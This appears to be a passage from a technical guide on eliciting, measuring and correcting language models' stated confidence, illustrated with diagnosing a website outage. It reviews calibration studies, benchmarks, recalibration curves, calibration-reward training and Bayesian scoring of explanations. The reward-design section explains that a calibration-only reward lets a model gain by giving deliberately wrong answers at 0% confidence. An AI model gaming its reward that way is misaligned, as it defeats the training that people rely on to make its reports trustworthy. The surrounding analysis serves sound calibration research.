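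The prompts that ask for several guesses, and those that ask for a phrase such as "likely", come from *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). They tested the prompts on chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 without further training. They took the idea of several guesses from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. To turn phrases into numbers, they used either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy on past questions. An engineer with records of old incidents can use the second method. If 55% of the diagnoses that the model called "likely" proved right, the engineer can read "likely" as 55%.

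Tian and colleagues also estimated P(True) for models whose token probabilities were unavailable. They asked the true-or-false question ten times and took the share of "true" replies. If the underlying probability is 70%, an estimate from ten replies is typically off by about 14 percentage points.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, combined prompting, repeated sampling and merging in one framework. If run i gives answer a_i with stated confidence c_i, one of their merging rules gives answer a the confidence

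C(a) = Σ 1(a_i = a) · c_i / Σ c_i, with both sums over all runs i.

Suppose two runs give the update as the explanation, with 90% and 80% confidence, and a third gives the certificate, with 60%. The update then scores (90 + 80) / (90 + 80 + 60), or 74%. Averaging only the two update runs would give 85% and leave out the third run. If every run states the same confidence, the formula gives the share of runs that agree, here 67%, so it adds little when a model nearly always writes "90%".

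Xiong and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence in each reasoning step and multiplied the results. A ten-step chain with 95% confidence in every step gets 60% overall, but the same reasoning split into twenty steps at 95% each gets 36%. The product therefore depends on how finely the model divides its reasoning, which is unrelated to what broke the website.

### Before or after the reasoning

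Before the model has reasoned about the failure, it has not named a cause, so its confidence can only be about its chance of finding one. That helps in deciding whether to call the model at all, but not in choosing between the update and the certificate.

Reasoning first can also make the model's stated confidence more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned by cutting the chain off at a set length or adding "Wait" to make it continue. When the model answered immediately, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80.

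Accuracy rose too, from 41% to 63%, but the factual questions suggest that better answers don't explain the gain in AUROC. On those questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Tian and colleagues found no benefit from a chain of thought in 2023, but they tested ordinary chat models and mainly measured calibration. For a current reasoning model, asking for confidence after the chain of thought is the better default.

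### The same context or a fresh one

The engineer can ask the model for its confidence in the same conversation as the answer or in a new one. Xiong and colleagues tried a new conversation because people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

Post-trained models express more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answer twice, once as the model's own message and once as part of the user's. Confidence was higher for the model's own message by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. The effect varied widely between models, and with stated percentages it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

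Calibration improved in nearly every case when the answer was presented as the user's. But lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence tends to improve calibration even when the model gets no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

A new call can still reveal that the model wrote the answer. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, introduces the answer as one the model gave earlier. To avoid the bias this can cause, the engineer can attribute the answer to someone else, as in "a colleague suspects an expired certificate", and leave out the original chain of thought so that the model doesn't repeat the same faulty reasoning.

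### With or without the rival explanations

A model that judges one explanation at a time can give high confidence to several that contradict one another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about the four options of each multiple-choice question one at a time. Qwen3 30B's stated percentages had a calibration error of 68 points. Since exactly one option in four is right, an error that large means the four percentages added up to at least 170% on average.

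Showing a model several possible answers helps it judge each one. Kadavath and colleagues put five of the model's own sampled answers in the prompt before asking whether a particular one was true. This clearly improved P(True) on short-answer questions, but helped less on long answers such as programs. The engineer could likewise list the causes found by the twenty chains and ask the model to give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

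The list also needs an "other" entry, though models may not use it properly. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, and even their largest model chose it too rarely. Their models are old, so this is worth retesting on past incidents by leaving the true cause off the list.

### The scale and the wording

When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, models mostly use only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of its replies and was right in only 79% of those.

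A scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better for every model. On a measure of how efficiently confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave the worst results. When Dai and Wang raised the minimum score from 0 to 60, the replies stayed clustered near the top of the scale, which suggests that the scores partly reflect a tendency to write certain numbers.

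Confidence phrases avoid the false precision of numbers but leave more room for interpretation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* deals with this by printing a percentage range beside each of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared changes to the answer prompt with changes to the confidence prompt, such as a new scale or "certainty" in place of "probability". Stated confidence was less stable when the confidence prompt changed (a stability score of 0.913) than when the answer prompt changed (0.986). An engineer who checks the model's confidence on old incidents therefore has to use the same confidence wording and scale for new ones.

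### Confidence in an explanation

"How confident are you in this explanation?" could refer to whether an expired certificate caused the failure, whether each step of the chain of thought is sound, or whether the chain reflects how the model reached its answer. The engineer usually wants to know the first, so it is better to ask for "the probability that an expired certificate caused this failure".

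In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked three GPT models how confident they were in their reasoning. The models rated either every step of a chain of thought or a list of the words in the question that mattered most. Their stated confidence averaged 94.46% across five sets of mathematical and common-sense questions. Most ratings were close to 100%, too uniform to show which explanations to trust.

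Their alternative was to reword each question ten times, or sample five new chains at temperature 1, and measure how well the new explanations matched the original. A small classifier identifies the steps in each chain that have an equivalent in the other, and the score is the number of those steps divided by the total number of steps in both chains. If three of the four steps in one chain match and four of the six in the other do, the score is 7/10. The score depends on the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so two chains can both conclude that the update broke the site and still score low because they give different steps for how it happened.

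Chains that led to right answers scored higher on average than chains that led to wrong ones. In four of the five question sets, higher scores were also associated with greater faithfulness, which Tanneru and colleagues measured by cutting chains short and checking whether the model's answer changed. They compared averages for whole question sets, so the result is weak evidence about any single chain.

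### What the number reflects inside the model

A model's stated confidence could be a guess it produces when asked, or a report of something it had already computed. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions and no written reasoning. They altered the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer for each token) and observed how its stated confidence changed.

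They focused on the line break right after the answer, where the model has no information that a confidence question will follow. Changing the activations there still raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated, while the same change one token later had no effect. When they copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged.

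Kumaran and colleagues then blocked information in parts of the prompt from reaching the point where the model writes its confidence. In a short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of replies, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break after the answer changed about 21%. They conclude that the model computes its confidence while answering, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it later.

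The stored signal reflects more than the probability of the answer's wording. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. But restoring only those activations after disrupting the answer recovered part of the original confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues don't claim that they are the only route. In a reasoning model, Magistral Small, the information was also spread through the chain of thought, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

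A stored confidence can still be wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one weighted sum of activations to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first sum had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

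Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations along one direction barely changes the reading on the other. The two readings can still rise and fall together from question to question, so the result doesn't mean that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

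Miao and Ungar also report that reasoning disturbs stated confidence. They estimated the directions again from differences between average activations. The cosine between them reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a confidence and a solution together. However, the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment therefore shows the effect of asking for both at once, and doesn't contradict Podolak and Verma, whose model reasoned before stating its confidence.

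Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) traced inflated confidence to particular components in the middle and late layers of two 3-billion-parameter models. They replaced a model's wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and found the components that responded most. Adjusting ten of them cut Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11. They searched for these components only in cases where the model was confident in its wrong answer and became less confident when shown the right one, so other kinds of overconfidence may work differently.

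Researchers disagree about whether a model has a usable confidence signal before it reasons. Podolak and Verma argue that it doesn't, because DeepSeek's stated confidence was almost useless without a chain of thought, and a second model could give about as reliable confidences from the chain alone. But poor stated confidence doesn't prove that the activations lack the information, and in at least one model they had it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its trivia answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while a simple classifier trained on its activations reached 0.84 on the same questions.

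## Whether stated confidence is calibrated, and how to correct it

Current models state fairly well-calibrated confidence on some sets of questions and badly inflated confidence on others, and the same model can do both. The engineer therefore can't judge a stated 90% for the expired certificate just by knowing which model gave it. The engineer needs to check how often the model was right when it stated about 90% in past cases of the same kind, and can use those cases to correct the figure.

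### How well calibrated current models are

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues rank 15 commercial models. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

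| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
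| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Five models did worse than the honest guesser, although each answered more than half the questions correctly. Newer models were usually better calibrated, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models.

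The order at the top is uncertain. The published margins of error cover only the variation between the three runs, not the choice of questions. Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so if their mean is 0.103, the standard error over 200 questions could be as large as 0.02. That is enough to change the order of the first few places, but not last place. Refusals also improve some models' scores. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, and each refusal counted as a random guess at 25%, which is penalized less than a confident error. The human tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

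Calibration was much worse in the *Humanity's Last Exam* results of February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46 points, compared with 7 points in the table above. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an error of 50 points, compared with 9. The exam uses a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight, but that can hardly account for such a difference. The choice of questions explains more of it. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, so the exam contains many questions that models answer wrongly but with high confidence.

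By November 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard had reached 54.8% accuracy, with a calibration error of 39 points. In early 2025, the models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Part of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone, because a model that always claims to be nearly certain has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy when it is right more often. But models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in calibration. Two entries with accuracy of about 46.5% have calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The leaderboard has no calibration figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent entry, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports seldom include calibration figures.

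Which of two models is better calibrated can depend on the task. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence after they had answered. Claude's calibration error was lower than GPT-5.4's on trivia (0.08 against 0.19) and mathematics (0.11 against 0.32), but higher on logic puzzles (0.47 against 0.29).

### Too many high values

The most common failure is that nearly all the stated confidence values are near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per mathematical problem from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 50%, and most wrong answers also had high values. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of values that a model states before any calibration training its confidence prior,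 which is unrelated to the prior probability of an explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a different pattern, with nearly all its stated confidence values either close to 25%, which amounts to guessing, or between 80% and 100%. The stronger models made a milder mistake on the unknowable questions, where they stated about 25% but were right more often than that. This may be because the wrong options written by a question's author can give away the right one.

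Hedges in the chain of thought are a poor substitute for the stated confidence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training in long reasoning makes models express uncertainty more often, but that these expressions are often unrelated to whether the answer is right, or accompany wrong answers more than right ones. If one chain about the website contains three maybes and another contains none, the engineer should not conclude that the second is more likely to be right.

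### Whether reasoning helps

Long reasoning can raise confidence in an answer that stays wrong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes one such case in gpt-oss-20b, an open model. The model's chain of thought starts with doubts, adds invented details that seem to support each other, and ends with a confident wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) measured the effect on questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From the low to the high reasoning setting, calibration error grew by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

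*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its thinking budget grew. The model had to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The best reasoning model chose the right label for 48.7% of the statements, and web search raised the best result to 89.3%. However, the reports print the label directly after each statement, so the search may have found the label itself.

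Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, R1-Distill-Qwen had a calibration error of 0.04, against 0.13 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, with almost the same accuracy. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but better calibrated, so the gain doesn't come only from better answers.

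To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. Deleting the passage where the model assessed its own confidence raised the calibration error on trivia only to 0.06, but deleting the alternative answers and the backtracking raised it to 0.16, about as high as with no chain. The useful part seems to be considering alternative answers.

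These studies conflict less than it seems from their titles. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while the studies with pessimistic findings extended the reasoning of models that already reasoned at length. When Yoon and colleagues forced longer chains by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve either. The choice of questions also affects the results, because any rise in confidence on a question the model always gets wrong counts as worse calibration, even if its confidence rises further on the questions it gets right. Lacombe and colleagues tested whether a model can predict experts' confidence, rather than whether it can judge if its own diagnosis is right.

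The results for GPT-5 fit this reading. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was about the same (0.121) at high effort. There are exceptions in both directions. Kale found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic puzzles rose from 0.34 before it answered to 0.47 afterwards, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.48 to 0.29. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer chains lowered stated confidence and improved calibration on tasks with many correct solutions. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models with unanswerable questions about videos, found that reasoning made one model 4 to 13 percentage points better at declining to answer and made another worse. The way a model learned to reason therefore probably matters too.

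For the website, the engineer should make the model consider the network and the certificate as well as the update. There is no good evidence that the highest reasoning setting makes the model's confidence more trustworthy.

### Recalibrating on past cases

The easiest correction adjusts the model's stated confidence without changing the model. Suppose the engineer has the model diagnose the hundred old incidents and state its confidence each time, and it uses only three values.

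| Stated confidence | Incidents | Right | Corrected confidence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 6 points |
| 85% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 9 points |
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10 points |

The corrected confidence is the share of past diagnoses with the same stated confidence that were right. If the model now states 95% confidence that the certificate is the cause, the engineer reads it as 70%, because 70% of past diagnoses stated at 95% were right.

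On these incidents, the correction reduces the Brier score from 0.31 to 0.22. Always stating the overall accuracy of 56% would score 0.25, so the raw confidences, taken literally, are worse than that constant, and the corrected ones are somewhat better. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because the correction doesn't change the order of the diagnoses. The calibration error drops from 29 points to zero, but only because the correction was fitted and tested on the same incidents. A valid test would fit the correction on half of the incidents and measure the error on the rest.

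A fitted curve needs fewer cases than a table and can handle values that the model hasn't used before. A common choice works with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

corrected log-odds = a · (stated log-odds) + b.

With a = 0.67 and b = −1.12, the curve turns 95%, 85% and 60% into 70%, 51% and 30%, which nearly match the table. It turns a new value of 90% into 59%. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the engineer has to replace it with something like 99% first.

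Neither method can distinguish between two diagnoses with the same stated confidence. If the model's stated confidence is always 95%, recalibration only replaces that figure with the model's average accuracy. To get more information, the engineer has to change the question, draw more samples or train the model.

### Averaging several ratings

Averaging several ratings of the same answer reduces random variation. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) kept the model's answer fixed, had the model write several assessments of it, and averaged the stated confidences. The Brier score improved only modestly, because the model usually gave nearly the same number each time.

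Averaging repeated confidence ratings of an answer improves the Brier score very little. If the ratings have variance v, averaging K of them lowers the expected score by v · (1 − 1/K). With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, v is 0.0025, so even an unlimited number of ratings would improve the score by only 0.0025. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that all the ratings share, such as being 20 points too high.

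Confidence ratings are more useful when the chains reach different answers. Damani and colleagues trained a model to state calibrated confidence, then weighted each vote by that confidence. Averaged over seven sets of questions, this was more accurate than a plain vote. Althoubi weighted votes using signals from models without that training and found no gain.

They also checked whether a model's average confidences in rival answers total at most 100%, as they should when only one answer can be right. Even after training, the totals exceeded 100% on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The engineer can run the same check without knowing any true causes. If confidence averages 90% in the chains that end with the update as the cause and 85% in those that end with the certificate, at least one of these figures is far too high.

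### A reward for honest confidence

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution, and the stated confidence makes no difference. Damani and colleagues changed the reward with a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is such a rule. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

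R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p · (1 − q)² − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted term is zero only when q = p, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the certificate diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, and stating 95% earns 0.43. A deliberately absurd diagnosis with a stated confidence of 0% earns nothing.

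Without the z at the front, that absurd diagnosis would score best, because it incurs no penalty while an honest 70% loses 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, encourage such deliberate errors. A logarithmic penalty fails even with the z, although it is also a proper scoring rule. A model that honestly states its probability p of being correct would then average p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer given 0% confidence would therefore score better than an honest 60%. Their proof covers any proper rule with a bounded penalty, provided that correctness has enough weight.

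Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of them with the relevant paragraphs missing. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 with the standard reward. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the standard reward and 0.40 for the base model, so training with the standard reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions.

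The trained models also wrote about their uncertainty before giving a number. Leaving out this step raised RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the model trained with the standard reward to do the same lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

### Why training leaves the high values in place

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, and most models hardly ever write a low confidence. Wang and colleagues put this into a formula. Treat the possible confidence values as options, and let π be the probability that the model writes a particular value, u that value's expected reward, and J the average reward over all values. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards the value is

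π · (u − J).

Suppose a diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right and the model chooses between writing 95% and 40%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for writing 40% and 0.54 for writing 95%. If the model writes 40% in 30% of its attempts, training pushes it towards that answer with a strength of 0.064. If it writes 40% in only 1% of attempts, the push is 0.003, about a twentieth as strong, even though the difference in penalty is the same.

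In one study that applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell during training, but the model continued to use few confidence values. It was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematical problems than on an easier one, yet its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The study reports that the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not improve during training. However, the final test results show an improvement, with an average AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

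Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 responses that are right, and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 is still 60%. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target value, since 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the examples, but reasoning only from those with right answers.

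Starting RLCR from this model reduced calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on other kinds of questions. Four other reinforcement-learning methods also improved. CalibSFT on its own lowered calibration error too, but on the other kinds of questions its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, meaning its confidence scores became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

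### Separating confidence from accuracy

In RLCR, one reward trains both the answer and the confidence. According to the theorem, the two goals don't conflict at the optimum, but training stops short of it, and an update that improves one can worsen the other. An alternative, ReDoubt, first trains the model for accuracy, then adjusts only the confidence. When Wang and colleagues compared the two methods without CalibSFT, they were almost equally accurate. ReDoubt's calibration error was higher on mathematics (16.9 points against 14.5) but lower on other questions (24.0 against 31.2). Training confidence separately may therefore help when the type of question changes, but this is one comparison on one base model.

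*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also applies its confidence reward only after the reasoning is complete. Most of the model's remaining errors then came with low confidence, and accuracy did not fall. *CALIBER* (2026) uses different targets to train the model's confidence before and after reasoning. The target before reasoning is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target afterwards is whether this particular answer is right.

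A second model can rate the answers instead. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the accuracy-trained model's answers were right. It matched RLCR's calibration error on mathematics and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. When it was trained on HotpotQA, its calibration error on the other question sets was 0.24, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. The classifier was as large as the model it rated, so running both takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't change the answers.

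Miao and Ungar separated solving a problem from rating confidence in the answer, without retraining the model. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activations when it stated low confidence from those when it stated high confidence. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference moved Mistral-7B's mean confidence on mathematical problems from 65% to anywhere between 23% and 99%. Steering the model this way while it was also solving the problem lowered its accuracy. They therefore had the model solve the problem in one pass and rate its confidence in another, where they steered the rating towards an accuracy estimate read from the activations. They report a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

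### Distilling agreement into a single rating

Sampling ten chains for every new incident takes a lot of compute. Cacioli tested whether a model can learn to state in one response the confidence that ten samples would have indicated, and registered the plan before collecting the evaluation data. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The number of correct answers to each question set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on answers paired with these targets.

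The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. But the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, which under the plan's rules meant the study should stop. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all of those with low confidence targets, so the model learned to write 95% because almost every remaining target was 95%.

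Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change from the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the gain. But the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and both values were too extreme: answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would fix that. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, a large loss in exchange for a better confidence signal, and the result comes from one small model and one training run.

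The targets counted right answers, not just agreement between answers, so building them required an answer key. If a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5% despite perfect agreement. The engineer could not build such targets for incidents with unknown causes. Targets based only on agreement would not need a key, but they would teach the model to be confident in its most consistent errors.

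### From quiz questions to explanations

A correction works only if answers given with 95% confidence are right as often in the new cases as in the old ones. RLCR's calibration error rose sharply when the questions changed. Kale's experiments suggest that new subject matter does more damage than a new language. Calibration stayed mostly the same when the questions were translated into Marathi, an Indian language, but became much worse on 201 new questions about local events, mainly from Marathi news outlets. A website's private configuration is also local knowledge, so a correction based on trivia questions is unlikely to suit it.

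Past incidents are a better basis for calibration, but the ones with a recorded cause may be the easy ones. Suppose a team established the cause in 60 of 100 incidents, and the model is right in 80% of those but in only 50% of the 40 that remained unexplained. Its accuracy measured on the recorded causes would be 80%, but its accuracy across all 100 incidents would be 68%. It is more reliable to pick a few incidents at random and investigate each until the cause is clear.

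The recorded cause must also come from a source other than the model. If the team closed old incidents by accepting the model's diagnosis, the comparison measures only whether the model repeats its earlier answers.

Some explanations will never be confirmed, such as an explanation of why visitors stopped using the site last spring. The engineer can instead ask the model for the probability of a consequence that someone can check, for example that visits fell more on phones than on computers. Good calibration on such consequences is some evidence about the model's judgement, but an explanation may be false even when its consequences are true.

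### A minimal check before use

These steps are the least that the engineer should do before entering a stated confidence in a calculation.

1. Fix the model version, the reasoning setting, the prompt and the confidence scale, and ask for the confidence in a separate call after the diagnosis.
2. Collect at least a hundred cases of the kind in question, chosen without regard to how easy they were, with causes that people established independently of the model.
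3. Fit a recalibration curve on half of the cases and use the other half only for testing.
4. Compare the corrected Brier score on the test half with the score for stating the overall accuracy every time. If the corrected confidence isn't clearly better, use the overall accuracy instead.
5. Read every wrong diagnosis with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Even if 50 such diagnoses are all right, the true error rate could still be about 6%.
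6. Repeat the test after any change to the model or prompt, and keep investigating a random sample of new incidents, including those where the model was confident.

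## Scoring an explanation by its prior plausibility and its fit to the evidence

If the model gives the expired certificate a probability of 70%, that number combines two judgements: how often certificates take this site down, and how well an expired certificate accounts for a security warning at midnight. An engineer who doubts the 70% can't tell which judgement to dispute. The share of chains that name a cause has the same problem, and it also rises when the cause is merely common in the model's training text. If engineers ask for the two judgements separately and multiply them, they can check or replace each one.

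### Prior times likelihood

In the first calculation for the website, the engineer supplied the priors and likelihoods. Suppose the engineer now asks the model for them. In the first prompt, the engineer tells the model only that the site went down one night and asks how probable each cause is. The model gives 50% to a faulty update, 10% to an expired certificate and 38% to a network failure, which leaves 2% for anything unlisted. In the second prompt, the engineer asks, for each cause, how probable a midnight failure with a security warning would be if that cause were true.

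| Candidate explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior | Share of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 28% | 60% |
| Expired certificate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0600 | 68% | 25% |
| Network failure | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.0038 | 4% | 15% |

As before, the posteriors cover only the listed causes.

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. The evidence is 12 times as probable with an expired certificate as with a faulty update, and the certificate was one fifth as probable beforehand, so the certificate ends up 12/5 = 2.4 times as probable as the update. Doubling all three likelihoods would change nothing, but doubling only the update's, from 5% to 10%, would cut the certificate's posterior from 68% to 53%. Few people could say whether 5% or 10% is the better estimate, so the engineer should check the small likelihoods most carefully.

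### Counting the same evidence twice

Using each cause's share of the engineer's twenty chains as its prior would count the evidence twice, because the model already had the midnight failure and the warning when it generated the chains. Multiplying these shares by the likelihoods gives 0.030 for the update, 0.150 for the certificate and 0.0015 for the network, or 17%, 83% and 1%. The 83% is too high because the warning raised both the certificate's share of the chains and its likelihood.

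The calculation overstates the odds of the certificate over the update because it starts from the shares of chains that proposed each cause instead of the model's priors. The priors give odds of 1 to 5, while the shares give 5 to 12, about twice as high. The evidence justifies raising the prior odds by a total factor of 12, to 2.4 to 1, but the calculation applies that factor after the doubling and gets 5 to 1. The shares can serve as priors if the engineer draws the chains from a prompt that leaves out the evidence. Otherwise the calculation needs importance weights, which divide out how often the model proposed each cause.

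Pieces of evidence can also repeat each other. Suppose the site's monitoring system logs a certificate error at midnight, caused by the same fault that visitors' browsers report. If the engineer treats the log entry as independent evidence with the same likelihoods, the certificate's posterior rises from 68% to 97%, although the entry adds almost nothing. For an explanation h and two pieces of evidence, the correct rule is

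P(e₁, e₂ | h) = P(e₁ | h) · P(e₂ | e₁, h).

Given that browsers show the warning, the log entry is nearly certain under every candidate cause, so it multiplies every score by about 1. The simplest safeguard is to put all the evidence in one prompt and ask for a single likelihood per cause, but that likelihood is hard to judge in one step when the incident report is long.

### Weighting explanations by entailment

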